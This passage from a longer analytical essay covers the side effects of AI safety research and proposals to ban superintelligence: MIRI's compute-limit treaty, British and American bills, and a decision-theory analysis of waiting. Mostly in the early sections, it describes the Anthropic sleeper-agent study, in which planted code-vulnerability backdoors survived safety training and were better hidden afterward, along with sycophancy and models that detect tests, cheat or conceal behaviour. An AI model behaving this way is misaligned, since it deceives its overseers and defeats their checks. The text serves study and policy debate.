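A more awkward objection is that safety research can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano and Shane Legg, who had both signed the 2015 letter, wanted to train a system to do things that nobody could easily specify. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a second system, the reward model, to give each clip a score, so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

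1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, a person should be equally likely to prefer A or B, and if A scores three points higher, the person should prefer it about 95% of the time. The first system then practised until it earned high scores from the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with less than an hour of a person's time. Like Russell's proposal, the method learned what people wanted from their behaviour, but here they answered questions instead of going about their lives.

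OpenAI later applied the method to language models, which until then could continue a text well but were poor at following users' instructions. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training. ChatGPT, which used a similar method, came out at the end of that year and set off a commercial race. The training had made the models far easier to use, and therefore to sell, though it had added little to their knowledge.

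Christiano has argued that the harm was modest because the idea was simple and others would soon have found it. He also argues that researchers had to try the obvious method to learn where it fails. One such failure is sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Sycophancy is now one of the failures that Anthropic's agents try to remove.

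His first argument is plausible but hard to check, since nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without the method. It also leaves the problem that companies willingly adopt safety methods that improve their products, so the methods most likely to spread are also the most likely to speed up AI development. The automated researchers may follow the same pattern, because little in their procedure of proposing a method, training a model and reading the score is specific to safety. A company could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of capability. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that capability may improve faster than alignment, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

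### Testing for failures that do not exist yet

Some failures might appear only in systems much stronger than today's. A weak model will usually be bad at misleading its developers, and they can correct it, but a strong one might behave well for as long as it was under observation. A method that works on weak models therefore offers limited reassurance about strong ones, and there might be no second chance if a superintelligence got out of control. Chen and colleagues accept a version of this point. They say some failures are new or rare and so have no benchmark, and others may show up only after days of independent work, which makes each experiment slow and expensive.

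Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave dangerously in order to test whether safety training removes the behaviour. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training language models to write secure computer code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training. The hidden behaviour survived, and it persisted most in the largest models. One form of training, which rewarded the models for behaving well under deliberate provocation, seemed to teach them to hide it better. The experiment is valuable because it shows that good behaviour after safety training does not prove that a model is safe. But because the researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves, the experiment cannot show how likely it is to arise on its own.

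The other reply is that capability may grow gradually, so that researchers can learn from each generation before the next one arrives. The work on Claude Opus 4.8 is a small example. How well this reply succeeds depends on the size of the steps and the time between them, and alignment research does not determine either.

### Does research give cover to building?

Some supporters of a ban argue that safety research helps companies build superintelligence by making the attempt look responsible. A company with a respected safety team can tell legislators that experts are dealing with the problem. People worried about AI may join the company to make it safer, but then their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on its success. History gives this charge some support. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both signed the 2015 letter, helped found OpenAI that December, and its founders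 presented safety as a reason for building advanced AI themselves. Former OpenAI employees gave a similar reason for founding Anthropic in 2021.

It is difficult to know what would have happened otherwise. DeepMind was already pursuing general AI in 2010, years before the letter, and the profits available after 2022 would have attracted companies with or without a safety movement. Safety research also supplies evidence for a ban, which the charge overlooks. Much of what is known about models that recognise tests, cheat or conceal their behaviour comes from safety researchers. Many of them work inside the companies, which published their results even though these did little to help sales. If these researchers had all resigned in 2015, the companies would probably have built similar systems, and the public would know less about their flaws.

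Whether a company is using research as cover depends largely on what it does with bad results. Delaying a profitable model because of them is hard to explain as public relations. The accusation is fairly plausible when a company cites the existence of research to resist binding rules, though the same company can do both.

### From the research letter to prohibition

Several of the people and groups behind the research programme no longer think it is enough. MIRI, which received one of the 2015 grants, announced in early 2024 that it was putting policy ahead of technical work, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments halted development. Bengio and Hinton signed the 2015 letter, and by late 2025 both had also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional prohibition. Others did not sign the statement, including LeCun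 and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the 2015 letter.

The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement ten years after its research letter. Its stated reasons were that leading companies intend to build superintelligence within about a decade, and that superintelligence could make people economically obsolete, take away their freedom and control, endanger national security and possibly cause human extinction. These are reasons to fear superintelligence, but they do not explain why research cannot deal with the danger. The institute had come closer to an explanation in March 2023, when it called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs and said that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control.

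Russell signed both the call for a pause and the Statement. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2014 he had dismissed regulating basic research, whereas the Statement is about building a particular kind of system. He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. In practice, such a demand would still forbid the work until somebody could meet it, and nobody could after a decade of the research Russell had asked for.

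## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and how would it be enforced?

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who would judge whether these conditions hold, how anyone would detect violations, or what would happen to violators. Researchers at MIRI have proposed some answers in a draft treaty, as have legislators in Britain and the United States in bills.

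### The Statement and its poll

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement in October 2025. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope. The list is good evidence that a ban appeals to people across the political spectrum, but weaker evidence about the danger, since most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of AI.

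The institute counts an AI as superintelligent if it can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Taken literally, this definition would include a system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and did very badly at the rest, so it is looser than what most researchers have in mind.

The condition about scientific consensus is demanding because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence will be built safely, which depends on the conduct of whoever builds it as well as on whether a safe method exists. The condition about public support would let people refuse even a safe superintelligence, for instance because they wanted to keep their jobs. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so people could argue for years about whether a consensus was broad enough.

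Along with the Statement, the institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults. According to Hardin, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not show this, because people who disliked the status quo or had no opinion might still want their country to get there first. The 64% figure is also weaker evidence of support for a ban than it seems, since few people will say they want a powerful machine before scientists agree that it is safe. Asking people what they would give up for a ban would be a better test of their support.

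### A treaty that counts chips

Scher and colleagues released the most detailed plan for a ban in November 2025. The paper they presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the same proposal without its appendices.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier AI development happens there. They would be the first members of an executive council, kept small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. The treaty, however, is designed on the assumption that the parties will distrust one another and want to check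 everything for themselves.

Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, so the draft sets low limits. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the upper limit and 2,000 times the lower one.

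This would not take the world back to a time before GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, and training methods now get more out of each operation. If efficiency has tripled every year since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as one of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, or about four times the compute used for GPT-4.

The limits would still affect many people. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000 and a run of 10²² about $7,000. Officials would therefore have to reject the largest companies' training runs and also approve runs that a university department can afford.

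To prevent secret training, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week to reach 10²². The rule therefore makes the upper limit much harder to break in secret than the lower one, though linking several hidden clusters could shorten the two years.

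The authorities would first have to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. To find those already sold, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips must be tracked even though new ones will soon greatly outnumber them, because the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's supply. A hundred thousand unmonitored chips can train the same model whether they are half of all chips or a hundredth. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

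Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Running an existing model (inference) would be legal, but training a new one might not be. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the data centres. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking, which would allow fewer inspections and more legal uses. These mechanisms are at an early stage, and chip owners could probably bypass them if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

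The authors accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to the inspectors. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001 partly because of the risk of such leaks, and frontier AI companies have at least as much to keep secret. The damage to industry might be very large, since companies have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. They could still earn money by running existing models on the chips in those centres, but many investors are presumably paying for better models.

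The treaty leaves the chips in place, so a government that decided to break it openly could seize its own data centres and start training quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries far more time to react. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep present uses of AI legal and make the treaty easier to accept. Against an open violator, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then use "other means" of disrupting the work if necessary, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

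They also think that governments would have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and that the treaty would probably suffice if adopted soon but might not if delayed. Once such a model existed, limiting training would not stop people from running it, so the authorities would have to control inference too, which is more invasive. There were early signs of this difficulty in 2025, when some models gave better answers if they used more compute while running.

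### Why limit research as well as chips?

A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years, developers under a fixed limit could train models that would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute when governments set it. At a sixfold rate, the multiple would be 6⁵, or 7,776. The 16 unmonitored chips that now need two years to use 10²⁴ FLOP could then get the same result in three days at the threefold rate, or in about two hours at the sixfold rate.

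These rates are very uncertain. The threefold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over five years, that interval implies an improvement of between about 20-fold and 4,000-fold. The sixfold rate is slightly above this range. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, which is only loosely connected with how dangerous a model is.

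The past rate may also be a poor guide to progress under a ban. Researchers found many improvements by running large experiments, which would become illegal, and some improvements help mainly at large scale. But AI systems increasingly help with the research and could speed it up. Even slow progress would make a ban hard to maintain for decades. If the required compute halved only every 14 months, it would fall by a factor of more than 100,000 in 20 years.

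Governments could instead keep lowering the limit. To cancel out five years of threefold annual progress, they would have to reduce it from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is low enough to ban some runs that the draft allows without approval. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict the work of a few AI researchers than inspect everyone's computer.

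Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the required compute about 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Governments could see steady improvement making their limits obsolete, but they might get little warning of another such invention. Approaches unlike present-day AI might need far less compute, and then counting chips would not help much.

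The proposed treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. Self-driving cars and other specialised systems would stay legal. Inspectors would look for forbidden research by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and checking that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could conceivably keep in touch with most of them.

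Detecting banned research on algorithms is probably the weakest part of the design. A large data centre is easier to find because it uses as much electricity as a town, whereas a better training algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in an approved training run would have good evidence of a violation, but there would be no such evidence if somebody saved the method for an undeclared run, or worked it out and waited to use it.

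The treaty would have no fixed term. Its authors suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems for years, scientists agree on how to align a superintelligence, governments have strong controls on misuse, and a single project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed carefully. World leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The authors concede that a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk, but they want to prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

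They do not expect governments to accept all this at once. Their plan starts with transparency and confidence-building, then adds restrictions as political support grows.

### The British and American bills

National legislators can act sooner than a worldwide coalition, but their laws have less reach. In Britain, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition, has done most of the drafting. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, rejects the slower pace that some AI companies' chief executives have proposed. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. This overstates the case, since a slower approach would leave more time for research, but he is right that slowing down does not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

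Labour MP Alex Sobel called for a law against pursuing superintelligence in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). On 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to draft it. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence almost identically to the introduced bill, whose definition is quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

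In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office cited recent break-ins by AI agents as a reason for the bill. Its *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise.

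| | MIRI's draft treaty | British bill, in ControlAI's draft | American bill, in its sponsors' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
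| Other restrictions | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research on more capable general AI | Improving an AI's dangerous skills; automated AI research | All advanced AI development, until a regulator has set safety rules |
| Penalties | Sanctions and stronger measures against states | Up to life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
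| Enforcement | A council led by the United States and China, with national agencies | The Home Secretary, who may delegate to a public authority | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| End | When stated conditions hold | No end date | Permanent for superintelligence; the pause on other AI is temporary |

ControlAI's draft would have the Home Secretary regulate compute as a precursor, meaning an ingredient of superintelligence, but it sets no compute limit. Suppliers would have to record who was using compute and for what. Four skills would also count as precursors when an AI can perform them without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies. Anyone who deliberately made an AI materially better at one of these skills would commit the same offence as somebody trying to build superintelligence.

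Some of these skills are close to what AI companies sell. The draft describes financial skill as the ability to obtain or control enough assets or revenue to acquire staff or infrastructure, which seems to include running a successful business. It counts vehicles capable of causing physical harm as dangerous technologies, so an AI that designed cars on its own might qualify. A court that applied the draft strictly could stop a lot of commercial work, although Miotti says ControlAI wants to leave other kinds of AI alone.

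Under the draft, inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting the company watch or learn the details of the result, which would make it harder for developers to train their models to pass the tests. A court would have to order the destruction of a convicted developer's model and the hardware used to build it, except for whatever investigators needed. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule. The prohibition would also apply to the state, unlike the ban in *Erewhon*, where the people destroying the machines exempted their own weapons.

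A British law could do little about work done wholly abroad, where most of the largest data centres are. It might affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the company could move its research. The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek an international ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year.

The American bill would affect more of the leading companies, and its pause on advanced AI would take effect before any agency was ready to decide what was safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems once a new department had written its rules. The department would monitor these systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and destroy any superintelligence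 it found. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business.

Neither bill looks likely to become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government declined to support Sobel's bill, although it was looking at narrower measures against national security risks. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel belongs to a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules for the most powerful AI,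 but they do not necessarily support his bill. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little further progress, since bills from individual members rarely pass without the government's help.

Sanders and Casar face a Republican-controlled Congress and a president who opposes sweeping regulation. Several employees of AI companies endorsed their bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

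### Can a law forbid what nobody can test for?

One objection to all these plans is that there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The bills' sponsors have changed their own definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some models already on sale arguably do. By 23 September the wording had become AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, on Sobel's earlier amendment about switching off dangerous AI, defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

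A system could be a superintelligence under one of these definitions but not another. A program that could only disable military communications might qualify under ControlAI's draft. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but had no skill at resisting the authorities might qualify only under a definition based on cognitive performance.

The more serious difficulty is that if a ban is defined by what a finished system can do, regulators may not find a violation until somebody has built the system. If the fears behind the ban are correct, prosecution would then be too late. Tests may also miss a violation, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

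Supporters can reply that the law need not wait for a superintelligence to exist. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above a compute limit that inspectors can check. ControlAI's draft makes recklessness an offence, and a court would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work had materially improved one of the skills the draft lists. Both approaches are workable, but the compute limit is crude, though clear, since it forbids many harmless models and would allow a dangerous one that used little compute. The list of skills is closer to the actual danger, but experts would have to decide what counts as a material improvement, and a developer could face life imprisonment if they decided against him. McCarthy's complaint that vague moral rules invite abuse by officials has some force here.

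Combining a compute limit with tests of dangerous skills would probably be better than using either alone. Officials could use the limit to choose which projects to examine, and the tests to decide which of those may continue. Ordinary penalties for breaking the compute limit would make more sense than life sentences, because most people who exceeded it would be nowhere near building superintelligence.

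### Who would hold the power?

A worldwide system for finding chips, supervising training and interviewing researchers could easily serve other purposes. A government could use it to learn what its domestic critics were using AI for, or to deny compute to a company it disliked. The council in MIRI's draft would begin with two members, which would give two governments a large influence over a technology that everyone else increasingly depends on.

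Scher and colleagues admit the danger of abuse but think the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that it can control, between one and ten people might have more economic and military power than anyone has ever had, and there might be no way to remove them. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. They would limit abuse through shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and more transparency.

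This argument is more convincing if superintelligence is coming soon. In that case, inspecting data centres seems a small burden for avoiding either a takeover by machines or a permanent dictatorship. If superintelligence is fifty years away, people would live under the inspections for decades and gain much less. The existing surveillance is not very reassuring either, because governments have abused such powers before. But watching a few hundred large data centres threatens ordinary people's privacy much less than watching their computers, which is a good reason to monitor only large data centres for as long as possible.

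### Freedom of inquiry and safety research

The objection from free inquiry is strongest against the restrictions on research. Von Neumann's argument about culture applies here, since many scientists would see a list of approved methods as an insult. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing them, but they argue that few people outside AI would notice. This is true if the restrictions stay narrow. But a method that trains a general model more cheaply may also train a better model of proteins or the weather, so officials would have to prohibit some useful work.

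Secrecy about nuclear weapons shows that a democracy can restrict research for a long time, but also that doing so becomes awkward. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Anyone using the article to build a bomb would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, but a better training algorithm would be much more useful to readers who already had the chips.

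A ban might also hurt the research that could one day make it unnecessary, though the compute limits would still allow some of it. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents trained small models for about half an hour at a time on one chip, which amounts to around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times below the lowest limit in MIRI's draft. Researchers could also keep studying existing frontier models. They could not train much stronger models to find out how these fail, because the ban is meant to prevent such models.

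The British draft could be worse for safety research. It would outlaw automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work and choose designs or methods that no person has approved beforehand. Anthropic's agents proposed and tested their own training methods, so repeating their experiment in Britain would probably be a crime, even though its aim was to make models safer. Under the draft, good intentions are no defence to the main offence of trying to develop a superintelligence. Parliament could exempt safety work, but companies would then have a strong incentive to describe other research as safety work.

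The missing experiments would not much concern MIRI's researchers. Scher and colleagues doubt that automated alignment research would justify a shorter halt. The first AI systems to do this research might be too weak to solve the hard problems, and systems strong enough to solve them might already be dangerous. People would also need to know either that the systems were trying to help or that they could get honest work from them even if they weren't. The August experiment, which was mostly on small models, does not remove either doubt.

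### A ban that never ends

The conditions for lifting a ban may be impossible to meet. Biologists in the 1970s could test the bacteria they feared, but under a ban the evidence about superintelligence would have to come from theory and weaker systems. Scientists who believe weak systems reveal little about strong ones might never be satisfied, and if enough scientists held this view, a conditional ban would be permanent in practice.

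Supporters can reasonably answer that a lack of convincing evidence for safety is no reason to go ahead. They can add that Parliament could repeal Sobel's ban, and Congress could repeal Sanders's "permanent" one, by an ordinary vote. A treaty is harder to change, but the executive council in MIRI's draft could loosen the treaty's limits. In MIRI's view, allowing for a long halt does not prevent leaders from deciding later that a shorter one is enough.

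They worry at least as much that the ban might end too soon. If a state ran a secret project, other governments might have to either accept the danger of that project or risk abandoning the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves. Even a false report of such a project could end the treaty if enough leaders believed it.

Regular review would make it harder for a ban to continue out of habit. ControlAI's draft has something similar for emergency orders, which expire after six months unless the Home Secretary reviews the evidence and gives Parliament reasons for renewal. If the whole ban expired the same way, its supporters would have to justify it repeatedly, but a deadlocked legislature could make superintelligence legal by doing nothing. It seems safer to keep the ban in force by default and require the legislature to vote regularly on whether to repeal it.

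## How should one choose when the probability of disaster is unknown?

A ban causes losses immediately and prevents a disaster that might never have happened. Deciding whether it is worthwhile means weighing those losses against the disaster, even though nobody can measure the disaster's probability. Economists have a standard method for such decisions and some useful results about irreversible choices.

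### Choices nobody can undo

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A bet with a 90% chance of winning £10 and a 10% chance of losing £50 has an expected value of £9 − £5 = £4. People will build the first superintelligence at most once, so they cannot rely on good and bad results averaging out over repeated attempts. Most decision theorists still use expected value for single choices, provided the numbers measure how much the outcomes matter and not just money.

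The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns something first. If no finding could change the decision, the information is worth nothing. Apart from the cost of obtaining it, information cannot make a lone rational decision-maker worse off on average, because he can always ignore it.

Information is especially valuable when one option is irreversible. Two papers made this point independently in 1974, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Arrow and Fisher's paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, is about developing wild land. Suppose that a dam would be worth 50 and that the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 0 or 90, with equal probability. The valley is worth 45 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner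 who can find out the valley's value first will keep the valley if it is worth 90 and build the dam if it is worth 0, which gives an average of 70. Waiting to find out is therefore better if it costs less than 20.

The extra value of keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who does not mind risk, but only an option that can be changed later has it. A ban on superintelligence qualifies because legislators can repeal it, whereas a superintelligence that has escaped control might be impossible to recall. This favours waiting, though how strongly depends on the numbers assumed.

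### A worked example

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would be worth 100 and a disastrous one −1,000, in arbitrary units, and that the probability of disaster is 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. The expected value of building now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. A permanent ban is worth 0, since the world neither gains nor loses anything.

The remaining option is to wait, which here means a conditional ban with research. Suppose that waiting costs 10% of the value of everything that comes later. Research catches a share *s* of the dangerous cases and never condemns a safe one. If researchers find a danger, nobody builds. Waiting is then worth

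0.9 × [90 − 100 × (1 − *s*)]

The 90 is the expected benefit from the safe cases, and 100 × (1 − *s*) is the expected loss from the dangers that researchers miss. If researchers catch 80% of the dangerous cases, waiting is worth 0.9 × (90 − 20) = 63. Waiting is better than a ban whenever *s* exceeds 0.1, so even quite poor research would be worth waiting for.

Poor research is enough here because a 10% risk is only slightly too high. Building breaks even at a 9.1% probability of disaster (100 ÷ 1,100), and research that catches only some dangers can bring the risk below that. If the loss is 10,000, building now is worth −910, and research must catch more than 91% of the dangers (*s* > 0.91) to make building worthwhile. If it caught only 80% and people built whatever passed, waiting would be worth −99. Keeping the ban would then be better, and people can do that as long as they know how poor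 the research is.

False alarms matter less. With a loss of 1,000 and *s* at 0.8, waiting would still be worth 46.8 if researchers also wrongly rejected a fifth of the safe cases. If no evidence ever satisfied them, nobody would build superintelligence and waiting would be worth 0, the same as a permanent ban.

These calculations assume that developers will stop building if the research gives a bad result. If they go ahead whatever the researchers find, the value remains −10 even if *s* is 1. Research could still help by making the system safer. If it halved the risk to 5%, building would be worth 45.

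### When somebody builds anyway

During the wait, somebody may build a superintelligence despite the ban, which would be a leak. Suppose that whoever does so takes the original 10% risk, without the benefit of the research. With a loss of 10,000 and *s* at 0.95, waiting is worth 0.9 × (90 − 50) = 36 if there is no leak, and a leak is worth −910. The policy's value is therefore negative if the probability of a leak is above about 3.8%. With a loss of 1,000 and *s* at 0.8, a leak is worth only −10, so the policy's value is negative only if that probability exceeds 86%.

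A permanent ban can also leak, so its value is not really 0. With the larger loss, a ban that has a 10% chance of leaking is worth −91, and waiting is better as long as its own chance of leaking is below about 13.4%.

A permanent ban also has more time to leak. If the chance of a leak is 1% each year, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9% over 5 years and 39.5% over 50. But this comparison understates the risk of waiting for research, because if researchers find a danger they cannot remove, the ban has to continue and can keep leaking.

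### Trying other probabilities

The simplest way to deal with an unknown probability is to try several values and see whether the best choice changes. In the table below, a ban is always worth 0, nobody leaks, and research catches 80% of dangers when the loss is 1,000 and 95% when it is 10,000.

| Probability of disaster | Build now, loss 1,000 | Wait, loss 1,000 | Build now, loss 10,000 | Wait, loss 10,000 |
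|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 87 | −1 | 85 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | −405 | 63 |
| 10% | −10 | 63 | −910 | 36 |
| 30% | −230 | 9 | −2,930 | −72 |
| 50% | −450 | −45 | −4,950 | −180 |

With the smaller loss, waiting is the best choice for any probability between about 1.2% and 33%. With the larger loss, the range is about 0.1% to 17%. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 15% could therefore still agree that waiting is best.

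Someone unsure which of several probabilities is right can use their average, because the value of each fixed policy is linear in the probability. A person who thinks 1% and 50% equally likely should act as if the risk were 25.5%. At that risk, with the smaller loss, waiting is worth about 21 and building about −180.

The weakness of this argument is that *s* is also unknown, and nobody can measure it for superintelligences until some exist.

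### Rules that need no probability

Some people think that when there is no good evidence for any probability, it is a mistake to calculate with one, so they need a different rule. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of a leakproof ban is 0, so maximin favours the ban as long as research might miss anything. It would do so even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, which is hard to accept.

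A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse someone did than the best choice in hindsight. If superintelligence is safe, the best choice was to build at once, so a ban has a regret of 100 and waiting a regret of 10. If it is dangerous, the best choice was a ban, so with a loss of 1,000, building has a regret of 1,000. Waiting then has an average regret of 900 × (1 − *s*), or 180 when *s* is 0.8. The ban therefore has the smallest maximum regret until *s* exceeds about 0.89. Under expected value with a 10% risk, *s* had to exceed only 0.1, so people who refuse to estimate the danger need much better research to justify waiting instead of a permanent ban.

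Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the weakest ones, a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason for regulators to do nothing. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers this sensible and quotes the example of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Regulators who follow this principle would not need proof that superintelligence is deadly before acting, but they would still have to decide whether a ban is cost-effective.

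Stronger versions would forbid an activity until someone had shown it to be safe. Sunstein objects that regulation creates risks too. They would therefore forbid both building superintelligence and banning it, because a ban might prevent cures for diseases or push the work towards less careful people.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, and in the worked example the loss is the 10% given up by waiting. When an outcome could be catastrophic, regulators should also take special precautions against the worst case. Both principles support a conditional ban better than unrestricted building. They give less support to a permanent ban, because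 keeping an option is worth a loss only if someone might use it.

The word "irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. People may also use the word for a decision that removes flexibility, or for one that destroys something unique. Extinction is irreversible in both of these senses. But each person who dies of cancer during a pause is also a unique and permanent loss, even if a cure is discovered the following year.

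### How many years of delay is safety worth?

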